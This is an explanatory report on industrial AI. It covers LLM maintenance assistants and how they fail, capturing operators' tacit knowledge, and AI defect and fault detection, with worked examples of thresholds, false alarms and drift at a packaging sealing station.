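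An LLM can either find an approved procedure or write a new one. If it only finds one, the worst likely mistake is choosing the wrong procedure, and the technician may notice that the pictures don't match the machine. If it writes the steps itself, it may leave one out, which is much harder to spot. For example, if it leaves out the step of checking a new sensor against a thermometer, a badly calibrated sensor could bring back the original fault.

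GPT-4o made an omission of this kind in the Oak Ridge test. Asked about precautions for handling clamp frames, it advised locking them in position but did not mention using both hands or watching for places where fingers could get trapped. The assistant with the manuals mentioned both. For hazardous jobs, it seems safer to let the LLM find and explain an approved procedure while ordinary software controls the order of the steps.

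### Where an answer goes wrong

The software can retrieve the wrong document before the LLM starts writing its answer. For example, a plant might have two sealing stations, bought eight years apart, that use different sensors. Their manuals may be almost identical, so a similarity search could easily return the wrong one. If the operator scans a code on the machine first, the software can search only the documents for that model.

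Outdated manuals cause a similar problem. If engineers fitted a different heater last year and nobody updated the manual, the assistant may give the old settings with a link to the exact page. The link makes the answer look more reliable, but it only shows where the text came from. Displaying the manual's date and revision number would give the operator a better chance of noticing that it predates the new heater.

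Maintenance records are often hard to use even when they exist. Pulse and colleagues cite a study at a large aerospace manufacturer in which jargon, abbreviations and inconsistent formatting made LLMs much less accurate unless people prepared the data carefully. Workers may also keep records in a local language such as Dutch while the manuals are in another. The Fraunhofer Innovation Platform (2025) describes this problem in a project with the Dutch manufacturer Mintres. At Oak Ridge, converting PDFs to plain text removed most of the formatting and all figures other than tables, and the researchers had to repair the files by hand. Such a conversion would remove any wiring diagrams needed to diagnose a fault.

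When no record fits, the LLM may invent a procedure. FactoryLLM tries to prevent this by returning a standard message if the search finds no relevant text. But a search for the ten closest passages will almost always return ten, whether or not they are relevant. An assistant is probably more likely to invent something when it has passages that look relevant but are not, such as instructions for a different kind of heater.

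The last problem can arise even when the answer is right. Richter describes a demonstration at SICK, a German sensor manufacturer, in which a technician asked Bosch's agent about a real production problem and said its answer was wrong. An hour later, he came back and said it had been right. The agent had found a deeper fault using data from another plant.

Richter tells the story to show how people came to trust the agent. But it also shows that a correct answer went unused for an hour because a recognised expert could not confirm it. A less experienced operator might have accepted the answer immediately, but might have accepted a wrong one just as readily. The agent would have been more useful if it had shown the data from the other plant or suggested a quick test, as the assistant at the sealing station did with the thermometer.

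### What companies report from factories

Bosch's Shop Floor AI Agent helps technicians when a production line stops. It gives them documented knowledge from the company's most experienced engineers at any time of day, according to IIoT World's *What Makes Industrial AI Trustworthy?* (2026), which summarises a sponsored panel that included a Bosch consultant. Bosch can combine the agent with a second one for maintenance. Together they analyse faults, guide servicing and write the documentation, and they can draw on error patterns from other plants in the same network, according to Bosch's *Hannover Messe 2026* (2026).

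Microsoft's Factory Operations Agent let people ask questions about production data in everyday language. Microsoft (2024) published an account of a pilot at the German parts manufacturer Schaeffler. An employee could ask, for example, "What caused the downtime on Line 3 yesterday?", which engineers might previously have spent hours finding out. A Schaeffler vice president said that workers no longer had to ask or phone a colleague, but the account includes no measurement of time saved.

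In February 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would retire the preview version of the product, and it did so on 30 May, less than six months after publishing the Schaeffler story. The company said the retirement was part of streamlining its products, so it is not evidence that the agent worked badly. But it is hard for a factory to build an assistant into its training and maintenance if the assistant is withdrawn within months.

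Microsoft has since worked with the consulting firms Accenture and Avanade on a new set of factory agents. The agents check the state of equipment, guide operators through troubleshooting, and can help request maintenance or order spare parts. The manufacturers Kruger and Nissha Metallizing Solutions were testing them in spring 2026, according to Verdict, and had not yet reported results.

Siemens sells several assistants under the name Industrial Copilot. Its maintenance version combines repair guidance with software that predicts failures. Siemens also planned to release a version by the end of 2025 that would let shop-floor operators query machine data and get help with errors. The table compares what the three companies have published about the effects of their products.

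| Product | Reported effect | Who reported it | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch's manufacturing agents | Problems solved up to 50% faster; nearly €1 million saved a year from one use in one plant | Bosch | None given |
| Microsoft's Factory Operations Agent | Faster answers about downtime, with no figure | Microsoft and Schaeffler managers | None given |
| Siemens's maintenance copilot | 25% less time on reactive maintenance, on average, in the first pilots | Siemens (2025) | None given |

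Bosch's 50% is a maximum, so it does not show what a typical customer should expect. Siemens's 25% is an average, which is more useful, but the company does not give the number of pilots or explain how it measured the time for reactive maintenance, which means repairing things after they break. That time could have fallen without any help from AI if the pilot plants had easier breakdowns than usual or managers watched repairs more closely during the pilot.

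Savings from other parts of a product can also make an assistant look better than it is. A customer quoted by Siemens said a pilot at the dairy company Sachsenmilch saved a sum "in the low six figures". That saving came from detecting a faulty pump early, which is a job for the prediction software rather than an assistant that answers questions.

A factory could test an assistant fairly cheaply by making it available on randomly chosen shifts. It would then compare how long similar faults took to repair with and without the assistant, and how often they came back within a week. The second measure matters because an assistant could speed up repairs by suggesting quick fixes. At the sealing station, raising the setpoint takes a few seconds and stops the leaks for a while, but it does not replace the failing sensor.

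## Recording what experienced workers know

An assistant can find a past repair only if somebody recorded it, and often nobody did. Much of what experienced workers know is tacit knowledge, which they use but have not written down. LLMs make it easier to turn a worker's explanation into a searchable record. They help less with knowledge that workers cannot put into words or have reasons to keep to themselves.

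### Why so much stays unwritten

Manufacturers want to record what experienced workers know partly because those workers are retiring. According to Industrial Equipment News' *How AI is Preserving the Wisdom of the Factory Floor*, more than 415,000 US manufacturing jobs were unfilled in 2025, and nearly half of the 3.8 million jobs expected to open by 2033 may also go unfilled. The article attributes the shortage to retirements and a shrinking supply of skilled recruits.

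Knowledge also gets lost between shifts. *LLM-Powered Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing among Factory Operators* (Kernan Freire, 2025) is a dissertation from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, and came out of the same project as the operator interviews described earlier. It describes a detergent factory where one operator runs a whole line at night, with few people to ask for help. If the day shift works out how to fix a recurring jam, the night operator needs a way to find out. Official instructions may not help. One operator told Kernan Freire and colleagues that his factory's standard working instructions dated from 2003 or 2004 and were still in Excel.

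Workers could easily explain some of this know-how if anyone asked. At one of the factories, an operator restarted a stopped filling machine by pouring water over a canister, a trick that was in no manual. Other know-how is harder to explain. Experienced workers can tell which vibration or clanking noise means trouble, as Fortune's *Let's train workers on industrial AI, not replace them* (2026) points out, but they may struggle to describe the noise well enough for a newcomer to recognise it. An operator at the sealing station could write "squeeze the pouch" but couldn't describe how a weak seal feels.

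The philosopher Michael Polanyi described the problem in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell". Kernan Freire's dissertation deliberately covers only knowledge that people can readily put into words, so its results don't cover the knowledge that is harder to record.

### Interviewing the worker after a repair

The most direct way to record what workers know is to ask them. For three days in May 2021, one of the Delft researchers played the part of an assistant, speaking over a headset to six operators as they worked. The researcher asked about a fixed list of topics: the symptoms, the machine part, the type of problem, the location, the current task, the solution and the root cause. If an operator said "it", the researcher asked which part they meant.

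The interview method turns a worker's spoken account into a structured, searchable entry. It misses whatever the questions don't cover and anything the worker thinks too obvious to mention. Factory noise interfered with the conversations, the headsets became uncomfortable, and the operators needed shorter interviews. The researchers therefore built a text version that used live machine data to suggest error codes and parts, which the operator only had to confirm.

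The last version used a form based on the "5-why" technique, in which the worker keeps asking why until they reach a root cause. At the sealing station, the seals were weak because the jaws were too cool, which happened because the sensor read too high, and nobody had replaced the sensor on time. An LLM then checked that the steps followed logically and did not conflict with existing entries.

Managers wanted such an interview to be long enough to capture every detail, while operators wanted to give only the information needed. One operator thought an error code and a short description would be enough. Another pointed out that some faults have no code, which is also true of the weak seals.

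LLMs can hold more open conversations, but these may not uncover more. *From Chat to Interview* (2026), a paper on software requirements, cites a test of six models in which free-form chat began with generic questions and often failed to bring out unstated needs. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) reports a much better result. Its agent questioned employees of simulated companies about undocumented data tables and recovered 94.9% of the information, often without ever talking to the person it came from. Real employees, however, are busy, forget things and sometimes prefer not to answer.

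Another option is to have experts think aloud while they work. *Expert Mind* (2026), an experimental system for the energy sector, combines such recordings with interviews and technical documents. Recording people as they work should catch details they would forget by the end of a shift, but they still have to be able to put those details into words.

### Reading old reports and shift logs

An LLM can also extract each symptom, cause and solution from years of issue reports and shift logs. This takes workers almost no effort, but it cannot recover what they left out. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University, describes a system that adds interviews to the written records to help fill these gaps. It sorts the combined material into rules, constraints, best practices, negative examples, unusual cases and skills. An AI agent using this material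 scored 89.58, compared with 79.75 for retrieval from the unsorted records and 70.63 for the model alone. This suggests that sorting and supplementing the records helps, although the developers ran the comparison themselves.

Messy writing is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Kernan Freire tested seven LLMs on 20 questions about factory manuals and informal issue reports. GPT-4 scored 97.5 out of 100 for getting the facts right and 95 for completeness, and it invented nothing. StableBeluga2, the best of the openly available models, scored 95 and 92.5. Guanaco 65B, an older open model, scored only 55 and 39.5 and often made things up. The test was small and one person graded all the answers, but the models date from 2023, and current ones would probably do better.

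The test counted an answer as factual if it agreed with the documents supplied. A model could therefore get full marks by repeating a false report, and false reports are common in factories. An operator told Kernan Freire and colleagues that workers often turned over maintenance cards to show a job was done when they hadn't done it. Operators also neglected the official reporting system, which they called unreliable, and some used WhatsApp to talk to each other instead. The researchers cite another study in which operators deliberately entered incomplete data to keep managers from seeing all of their work.

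Operators sometimes left information out of the log unintentionally, because after eight hours of frequent problems they found it hard to remember everything the next shift needed to know. One version of the assistant showed them graphs of the shift's production as a reminder. A dip in output at two o'clock, for example, might prompt the sealing operator to record a change of film they would otherwise have forgotten.

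### Learning from what skilled operators did

Machine data record what operators did, whether or not the operators can explain it. In *Charlie and the Semi-Automated Factory* (2023), Park, Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, studied six months of data from a tyre-building machine in a large factory. The machine stops often because rubber changes with temperature and humidity, and there is no standard way to deal with each problem. Eight operators made 57,141 tyres and changed settings 44,405 times. Each operator made roughly 220 changes per shift, too many to explain in a report.

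The researchers turned the logs into six measures of how operators interacted with the machine and four of their working conditions. For example, some operators adjusted settings early to prevent a stop, while others waited for the machine to stop and then responded. A regression model then related these measures to performance. Its fit, *R*², is the share of the variation in performance that the model accounts for:

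*R*² = 1 − (unexplained variation / total variation)

The results were about 0.50 for two measures of performance and 0.36 for the third. Operators' responses after a problem were closely related to output and cycle time, while early adjustments were more closely related to how often alarms came back.

So the logs contain information about skill, but these figures do not show how much of the difference between operators comes from know-how, because working conditions account for part of the fit and the group had only eight people. The data also leave out the reasons for operators' changes. A log might record that an operator lowered the pressure at 10:42, but not that the rubber felt softer than usual. A newcomer who copied the change on a day with stiffer rubber could make things worse.

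An LLM may be able to infer some of the missing reasoning. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with maths tutors. They gave GPT-4o conversations in which a pupil had made a mistake, along with replies from novice and expert tutors, and asked it to write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. They then asked 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring to respond to pupils' mistakes, giving each person either the LLM's steps, steps that expert tutors had described in interviews, or no guidance. The LLM's steps closed more of the gap between novices and experts than the experts' own steps did.

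This is good evidence that people's behaviour can reveal more than their explanations. But tutoring by text is an easy case because the transcript contains nearly all the information the tutor had, whereas a tyre machine's log doesn't record what the operator heard or felt.

### How a mistake reaches every shift

Managers at the detergent factories required an expert operator to review each worker's draft, along with the LLM's comments on it, and approve the entry before it was added to the knowledge base. This review takes up the time of the people the factory can least spare, and it may also remove useful tricks. Kernan Freire and colleagues cite a study in which operators who wrote training material together described the standard procedure and left out their informal know-how. A reviewer might likewise delete the tip about pouring water. Some tips should be deleted, such as those that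 bypass a safety guard.

Review can also miss mistakes that look like successes. Suppose the sealing operator records a higher setpoint as the solution to weak seals, although it only hides the failing sensor. The LLM would find no contradiction, and the reviewer may have used the same remedy. If the seals hold for a few days each time, operators may add reports that seem to confirm the entry. A bad entry can mislead every shift and perhaps other plants, not just the one team that a colleague's bad tip would reach.

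A reviewer could catch this mistake by asking what measurement confirmed the cause. The assistant could also ask a week later whether the fault had come back. Kernan Freire and colleagues recommend letting operators give feedback on entries and having the software look for entries that conflict or are out of date. One manager in their study saw a small risk that someone would deliberately enter false information, but honest mistakes are probably the bigger problem.

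### Who keeps the entries current

A correct entry can become wrong when the factory changes. One operator said that engineers sometimes modify a machine to run faster, which would make an old tip about speed useless. Another said that the biggest challenge with earlier systems had been keeping them up to date, because nobody had the time. A third warned that an outdated system becomes useless, but said that uploading documents was not the operators' job.

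All of the methods above still require this work, although AI can reduce it. When engineers install a new heater, software could flag every entry that mentions the old one, but somebody would still have to decide which entries remain true. Holmes suggests giving senior employees time to explain exceptions, document past decisions and review what newer colleagues will read. That seems more realistic than expecting operators to do this while running a line.

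Kernan Freire and colleagues also advise putting the most effort into recording the most useful knowledge. A costly, recurring fault that only one person can fix deserves a long interview, while a minor jam may need just a one-line note.

Such systems can work without advanced AI. Xerox's Eureka project let service engineers collect, validate and share repair tips, and reportedly saved the company $100 million. Xerox involved the engineers throughout the design and encouraged local champions to promote it. This suggests that the main obstacle for many factories is organisational rather than technical.

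### Asking a colleague instead

Workers may prefer to ask a nearby colleague even when there is a good record to consult. Kernan Freire had four managers and five operators from a detergent factory try an LLM-based assistant. They asked it questions, filled in a report about a recent problem and uploaded documents. They liked having information easily available, and one praised the assistant's quick responses. But one operator said it was faster and easier to ask an expert colleague nearby, and another thought operators might benefit more from traditional ways of finding information. A manager worried about wasting time searching for a solution that nobody had recorded.

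These nine people appear to be among the 40 participants in the longer study, so the two sets of findings are not independent. Several operators in the longer study preferred to learn from other people, but neither study counted how many would choose a colleague if one were free. The nine could not use the assistant while running the line because the factory considered that too risky.

Kernan Freire accepts that the assistant was inferior to human experts and presents it as a backup for when no expert is available or the expert has forgotten the solution. This role makes sense for the lone operator on the night shift. Using the record to justify putting fewer experts on the other shifts would be a mistake, because operators who talk to each other less have fewer chances to pass on knowledge that nobody can write down.

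### Why workers hold back

Some managers at the detergent factories suspected that operators hid what they knew in order to keep their position. One operator said management had accused him of this because of a misunderstanding. These accounts don't establish how common it was for operators to withhold knowledge.

In a survey of 4,000 knowledge workers in four countries, 35% said they were withholding knowledge to protect their jobs, and 38% were reluctant to train others in their personal strengths, according to Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025). Factory operators may behave differently, but they have similar reasons to worry. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) describes companies that want employees to turn their experience into prompts and workflows so that the work can continue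 after they leave.

*These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reports that factory workers in India are being asked to wear cameras that record how they do their jobs, with the ultimate goal of training robots to take over. A worker could reasonably hold back in that situation.

The Delft researchers' answers mostly address surveillance. They kept the tracking data from managers, kept contributors anonymous and, where they could, talked to operators without managers present. But anonymity means that readers cannot ask a contributor what an entry means, and contributors get no credit. The researchers also recommend deciding with operators which knowledge to share, and presenting the assistant as support for operators' skill.

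None of this stops a company from keeping the knowledge and letting the worker go. A promise about jobs or training for new roles would address that fear more directly. Holmes cites Ingka Group, an IKEA retailer, which reported retraining 8,500 call-centre employees while a chatbot took over simpler inquiries, though he notes that this is not evidence about factories. Pay and working time probably matter too. Kernan Freire and colleagues found that expert operators who already trained newcomers as part of their job were the most motivated to share their knowledge.

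### What a control model cannot learn from the record

Gaps in the record matter more when software acts by itself. Suppose the packaging plant uses two films that no sensor can distinguish, but an experienced operator can feel that one is thicker. The operator sets the jaws to 156 °C for the thicker film and 150 °C for the other. The log records the setpoints but not how the film felt.

A model trained to copy the operator would be given identical readings followed by 150 °C on some days and 156 °C on others. If the films are equally common and training minimises the squared error, the model will output 153 °C, which may suit neither film. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the data don't distinguish the two films. The model would do less harm as an assistant, since the operator could feel the film and ignore the suggestion.

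The plant could supply the missing cue by installing a thickness gauge or asking the operator to enter the type of film. *IM-Chat* (2025), a KAIST system for injection moulding, similarly uses a model that infers machine settings from conditions such as temperature and humidity. Kernan Freire and colleagues list air temperature and varying raw materials among the reasons operators find it hard to share advice on settings. Sensors can easily measure air temperature, and can at least partly measure the variation in materials.

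An autonomous controller could also learn without imitating operators, by trying different temperatures and measuring the strength of the seals, even if no operator had explained how thick film feels. But it would need a fast, trustworthy measurement of seal strength, and the plant would have to accept some bad pouches while it learned. Without that measurement or a way to identify the film, the plant still needs the operator to choose the setpoint.

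## AI that detects defects and faults

Choosing the right jaw temperature may depend on how the film feels, but a bad seal often leaves visible marks, such as a wrinkle or a gap in the bonded strip. A detector only has to find such marks on a product, or signs of trouble in a machine. When defects are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alerts. It can still save a lot of work, because people can usually check an alert quickly.

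### From an image to a rejected pouch

At the sealing station, a camera photographs each pouch as it passes under a fixed lamp. Software crops the image to the seal, and a model scores how suspicious the seal looks. If the score is above a threshold, the software can alert the operator, signal the PLC to blow the pouch off the belt with an air jet, or stop the line.

Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, describe this process for a machine that inspects strips of five plastic vials filled with liquid. The machine uses three photographs of each strip and divides each vial into four regions, which makes 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 small images. An autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, processes each one. It trained only on good vials, so it rebuilds normal plastic well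 and scratches or burns badly. The score measures the mismatch:

score = 1 − SSIM(original image, rebuilt image)

SSIM, or structural similarity, equals 1 when the two images are identical. If any of the 60 scores is above the threshold for its region, the machine rejects the whole strip. The operator's screen then shows a heatmap of where the two images differ most. The software has half a second to do all this before the next set of photographs.

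Rejecting a strip because of one bad region lets few defects through, but it gives every good strip 60 chances to be wrongly rejected. If one good image in a thousand scored too high, and these errors were independent, the machine would reject about 6% of good strips. Ferrari and colleagues had to adjust their thresholds for this reason.

### Learning the defects or learning what is normal

A defect classifier, like the Philips model described earlier, trains on labelled examples of good and bad products. It can learn to tell a wrinkle from a burn, which helps the operator find the cause, but it may miss a defect unlike any in its training set. An anomaly detector, such as the one for vials, learns only what normal products look like. It can catch new kinds of defect, but it also flags harmless oddities, such as a smudge of ink near the seal.

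Factories often choose anomaly detectors because they have thousands of good products to photograph and few bad ones. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the car parts maker Valeo and the chip maker Intel, found that adding examples of defects helped less than one might expect. The paper compared models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen bad part a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50%. On a difficult set of images with real defects, the best model trained on 1,000 defective parts scored 89.0%, and the best trained only on good parts scored 88.0%.

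Anomaly detectors still depend on people to select images of good parts for training. In one test, replacing 16% of those images with images of defective parts lowered the best model's AUROC from 89.2% to 84.7%. Both kinds of model also have difficulty detecting missing features. A pouch without its tear notch has no strange mark on it, so a model must have learned that the notch should be there.

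### Monitoring the machine

Condition monitoring looks for faults in equipment instead of products. Sensors record vibration, sound, temperature or electric current, and software summarises each stretch of the signal in a few numbers, such as its average or its strongest frequencies. It then compares these numbers with the machine's normal behaviour. One simple score is

score = |*x* − *μ*| / *σ*

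where *x* is the new value, *μ* is the normal average and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the value normally varies.

Suppose the jaw heater normally draws 400 watts, and its hourly average varies with a standard deviation of 6 watts. If the jaws are at 143 °C instead of 150 °C, the heater may draw only about 378 watts. The score is 22 / 6, or about 3.7, so a threshold of 3 would trigger an alert even though the temperature sensor still reads 150 °C. If the hourly averages follow a normal distribution, a healthy heater would also trigger a false alert about once every 370 hours. A slower line could also lower the power, so a technician would still have to measure the jaws' temperature.

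Modern systems combine many signals to detect faults. *Industry Turns Up the Dial on AI* (Automation World, 2025) describes a mining company that uses Rockwell Automation's software to analyse data from the electric drives of its ventilation fans. The software found misaligned fan blades, and Automation World reports that the company avoided unplanned downtime as a result.

*Process Integrated Computer Vision for Real-Time Failure Prediction in Steel Rolling Mill* (2025) describes a system that combines cameras with process signals. The system detected 92.5% of vibration anomalies and 90.7% of misalignments, with a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. According to the paper, it helped prevent nearly 10 cobbles in a month, which are pile-ups of hot steel that has left its path through the mill.

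The detection rates are stronger evidence than the number of cobbles prevented, because nobody can observe a pile-up that did not happen. Condition monitoring has the same problem. If a technician replaces a bearing after an alert, nobody can know how long the old one would have lasted. To find out whether the system reduces failures, engineers would have to compare similar machines with and without it.

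### Why most alerts can be false

A missed defect is a bad product that the detector passes, and a false alarm is a good product that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged products that are really bad:

precision = true alerts / (true alerts + false alarms)

Suppose the sealing station makes 10,000 seals in a shift, 0.5% of them defective, and the detector catches 95% of bad seals but wrongly flags 2% of good ones. The defect rate is realistic, since 0.6% of parts in a Bosch production dataset are defective, according to *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026). On average, the detector would catch 47.5 of the 50 bad seals and flag 199 of the 9,950 good ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would be 47.5 / 246.5, or about 19%.

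Accuracy can be a poor measure of a detector's usefulness. The detector in this example is 98% accurate, but one that passed every pouch would be 99.5% accurate without catching any defects.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed defects. The table shows how this might work at the sealing station. The middle row repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates.

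| Threshold | Bad seals caught | Good seals flagged | Missed defects | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 2–3 | 199 | 19% |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 0–1 | 995 | 5% |

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Going from the middle threshold to the low one catches two more bad seals on average, but also causes 796 more false alarms. That makes sense only if a missed defect costs at least about 400 times as much as a false alarm, which might be true for a sterile medical product but probably isn't for a bag of crisps.

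### What a second look adds

A detector can usefully select pouches for a person to check even if four out of five of those it flags are good, although that error rate is too high for it to reject pouches on its own. The operator checks about 247 pouches instead of 10,000, which at ten seconds each takes about 41 minutes instead of 28 hours. If the operator makes no mistakes, the 199 good pouches go back on the belt. Only about one in 3,900 of the pouches the detector passed is bad.

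The operator never sees the two or three bad seals that the detector missed, so the second look cannot catch them. An operator who also wrongly cleared one in ten of the bad pouches that the detector caught would reduce the overall catch rate from 95% to about 86%, so the value of this arrangement depends on how carefully people check.

*A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division of work, based on workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers. AI monitors production continuously and raises alerts, while people examine individual cases and confirm or override the AI's result. People can also call up cases without an alert to look for defects the AI missed. Their corrections can help improve the model.

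Silverline, a Turkish kitchen-appliance factory, has tried AI-assisted inspection on a working assembly line. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot arm moves a camera around each cooker hood, a model flags suspicious areas, and the operator decides whether to accept the hood. The detector was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the illuminated button icons looked like defects. The developers considered this acceptable for a pilot because an operator checked every flagged area.

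The time needed to check a hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the number of operators at the station fell from three to one. These gains were not all due to the defect detector, because a second robot took over some functional tests. The developers say the system augments workers rather than replacing them, but a plant that needs one operator instead of three could use it to cut jobs.

Operators at Silverline also looked at the hoods 82% less often. This reduced their mental workload but gave them fewer chances to spot defects the detector missed. Ünal and colleagues do not report how many defects it missed. Several operators were wary of delegating quality decisions to the AI.

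Circuit board factories have long checked solder joints in two steps. A conventional inspection machine checks the joints, and people re-examine the boards it rejects. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) studied data in which about 99% of the flagged items were fine. Plants tolerate so many false alarms because a faulty board that slips through causes much more trouble later.

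A second model can remove some of these false alarms before they reach a person. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) cites a case in which a second stage raised a detector's F1 score from 46% to 78%. The F1 score combines precision with the share of defects caught. The paper warns that filtering too aggressively can hide real defects.

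### Test scores and production results

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks products, regardless of threshold, so a high AUROC does not show a plant owner how many defects the detector will catch. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 97.4%. At a threshold that flagged 6.8% of good products, it caught only 70.7% of small point defects. The share caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, depending on which good images Deng used to build the detector and set the threshold.

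A plant can set a threshold using only good products, but it needs enough of them. Suppose it uses the highest score among *n* good seals as the threshold. The chance that this threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 1% is at most 0.99ⁿ, because each of the *n* seals would have had less than a 99% chance of scoring no higher. For 95% confidence that the rate is 1% or lower, the plant needs at least 299 seals, the smallest number for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. Deng's method generalises this reasoning to other thresholds. It limits false alarms but not missed defects, and it holds only while new seals come from the same conditions as the old ones.

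Baitieva and colleagues used a measure closer to what a factory needs, the share of good parts a model can clear while missing 2% of the bad ones. Some of the models they tested have nearly perfect AUROC scores on a popular laboratory benchmark. On Valeo's images of real defects, none could clear more than 28% of good parts at that miss rate, so people would have had to inspect the rest.

The vial inspector did much better on its own product. Ferrari and colleagues tested it on 141 defective and 120 good products, and it caught about 97% of the defective ones and passed about 96% of the good ones. The customer sensibly required it to do at least as well as human inspectors on the same products, but the paper does not give the inspectors' scores. More than half of the test products were defective. If only 0.5% of strips on the production line were defective and the error rates stayed the same,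 about one in nine rejected strips would be defective.

Other detectors are not ready to work alone. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot cell in a real factory. The cell's automatic checks detected 78% of soldering failures, and the paper concludes that periodic human inspection "remains necessary". Companies also use detectors without publishing results. In *'It can outthink me'*, Hsu (2026) reports that GE Appliances uses cameras trained to detect errors on the assembly lines at its plant in LaFayette, Georgia, but does not give their error rate.

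### When the film, the lighting or the tooling changes

A detector can become less accurate, a problem engineers call drift, when new film reflects light differently, a lamp fades, or a replacement jaw leaves a different pattern on the seal.

Pfab and Rothering show how misleading a test can be when it ignores drift. They trained models to clear false alarms from the circuit-board inspection, aiming to remove at least 40% of manual checks while letting through no more than 1% of real defects. Two types of model met both targets on average in a conventional test, which mixed older and newer data at random. But the models let through about 5% to 15% of defects when tested on later data from the same production. No faulty boards escaped, because the test used recorded data, but the models would have exceeded the 1% limit as soon as the factory started using them.

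Image detectors also perform worse when image conditions change. Baitieva and colleagues added noise, blur, shadows and other distortions to their test images. The most robust model's AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and another's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, no better than guessing. In a test on aero-engine blades, real changes in background, lighting and camera angle lowered the best model's score by only three points, but lowered another's by 17.

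Some of these changes would seem trivial to a person. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that replacing only the background of the images lowered detectors' scores by 1.7 to 16 points. In *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), changing only the lighting lowered AUROC by up to 6.7 points. Performance suffered when images were too dark but changed little when they were too bright.

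Drift can cause more false alarms or more missed defects, and operators are much more likely to notice the false alarms. If a new matt film raised the false-alarm rate at the sealing station from 2% to 10%, the operator would face nearly 1,000 false alarms in a shift. If a fading lamp instead reduced the catch rate from 95% to 70%, 15 bad seals would escape instead of two or three. Alerts would fall only from about 247 to 234, too small a drop to seem suspicious.

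Plants can prevent some drift by controlling lighting and glare. Silverline added lights and an anti-glare lens and retrained its model on images taken under the new lighting. A plant can also recalibrate a detector for each new batch. In *SPARC*, Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) estimated which variations in a new batch were harmless, using eight images of products that people had confirmed were good, and then made the detector ignore those variations. This raised one detector's AUROC from 68.7% to 83.6% on a benchmark with changing lighting, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on the aero-engine blades.

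Checking eight pouches from each new roll of film would take very little time. But people also have to keep inspecting products that the detector has passed to find out how many defects it misses. Pfab and Rothering point out that the model was supposed to remove this work, and they suggest checking a random sample.

### Why detection is easier to accept than control

An operator can check an alert about a weak seal by pulling on the pouch. A recommendation to raise the jaw temperature is harder to check, because the operator has to predict how it will affect seals the machine has not made yet.

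Detection errors also tend to do less damage than control errors. Most false alarms waste a few seconds of someone's time or one good pouch, and a missed defect usually affects one product. But if the line makes 10,000 pouches in an eight-hour shift, half an hour at the wrong temperature could spoil 625 of them, compared with the two or three bad seals that the detector misses per shift.

A plant can also measure a detector's performance before relying on it. For a few weeks, the detector could score every pouch while the plant still used its existing inspection to reject pouches, so the detector's mistakes would do no harm. A controller is harder to test this way, because engineers can record the temperature it would have set but can't observe how the seals would have turned out at that temperature.

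Even for a detector, a comparison with the old inspection can mislead, because that inspection may miss the same defects. Checking 500 of the pouches that the detector passed would probably not reveal any misses, since only about one in 3,900 is bad. A better test is to put pouches with known defects on the line and count how many the detector catches.

These advantages shrink when a detector becomes the only inspection. If it cannot detect a new kind of leak, the plant may not learn of the leaks until customers complain. In food production, undetected leaks could make people ill. In *Trust, but verify*, Muriki, a food safety and quality assurance manager, argues that AI used as a critical control point (a step where a food producer must control a hazard) needs the same validation as any other critical control point.

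How much a false alarm disrupts production also depends on how the plant responds. If every alert stopped the sealing line for two minutes, the 199 false alarms would take up more than six and a half hours of an eight-hour shift. The plant could instead stop the line only after three flagged pouches in a row. If false alarms were independent, they would stop the line about once in seven shifts, while a serious fault would still stop it quickly. Glare can affect many pouches in a row, so false stops would probably be more common in practice.

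Automatic rejection is an autonomous action, since no one approves each decision to discard a pouch. Its effect is limited, because it doesn't change the machine's settings and the operator can retrieve a pouch from the reject bin. In a plant that uses it, people still control the process but don't make every quality decision.

### Why intervention has advanced more slowly

Brandon Speweik, head of manufacturing at GFT Technologies, told Robotics & Automation News in 2026 that "detection has matured faster than intervention." GFT has demonstrated a system for car factories that finds defective parts and then moves them, removes them or refers them to a person.

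Speweik says that manufacturers are generally happy to let such a system act on clear cases, like an obviously misaligned part or an unreadable label, but want people to decide the ambiguous ones. The system therefore needs two thresholds instead of one. At the sealing station, it could pass pouches with low scores, reject those with high scores and send the rest to the operator.

Removing a bad part requires the camera, the robot and the line to work together within seconds, often around machines that are 20 or 30 years old and have no modern data connections. Correcting the process that made the part is harder, because the AI would need authority over equipment it currently only observes. Speweik says most plants are not ready for that and "likely won't be for a while". His company would gain from faster adoption, which makes this admission more credible.

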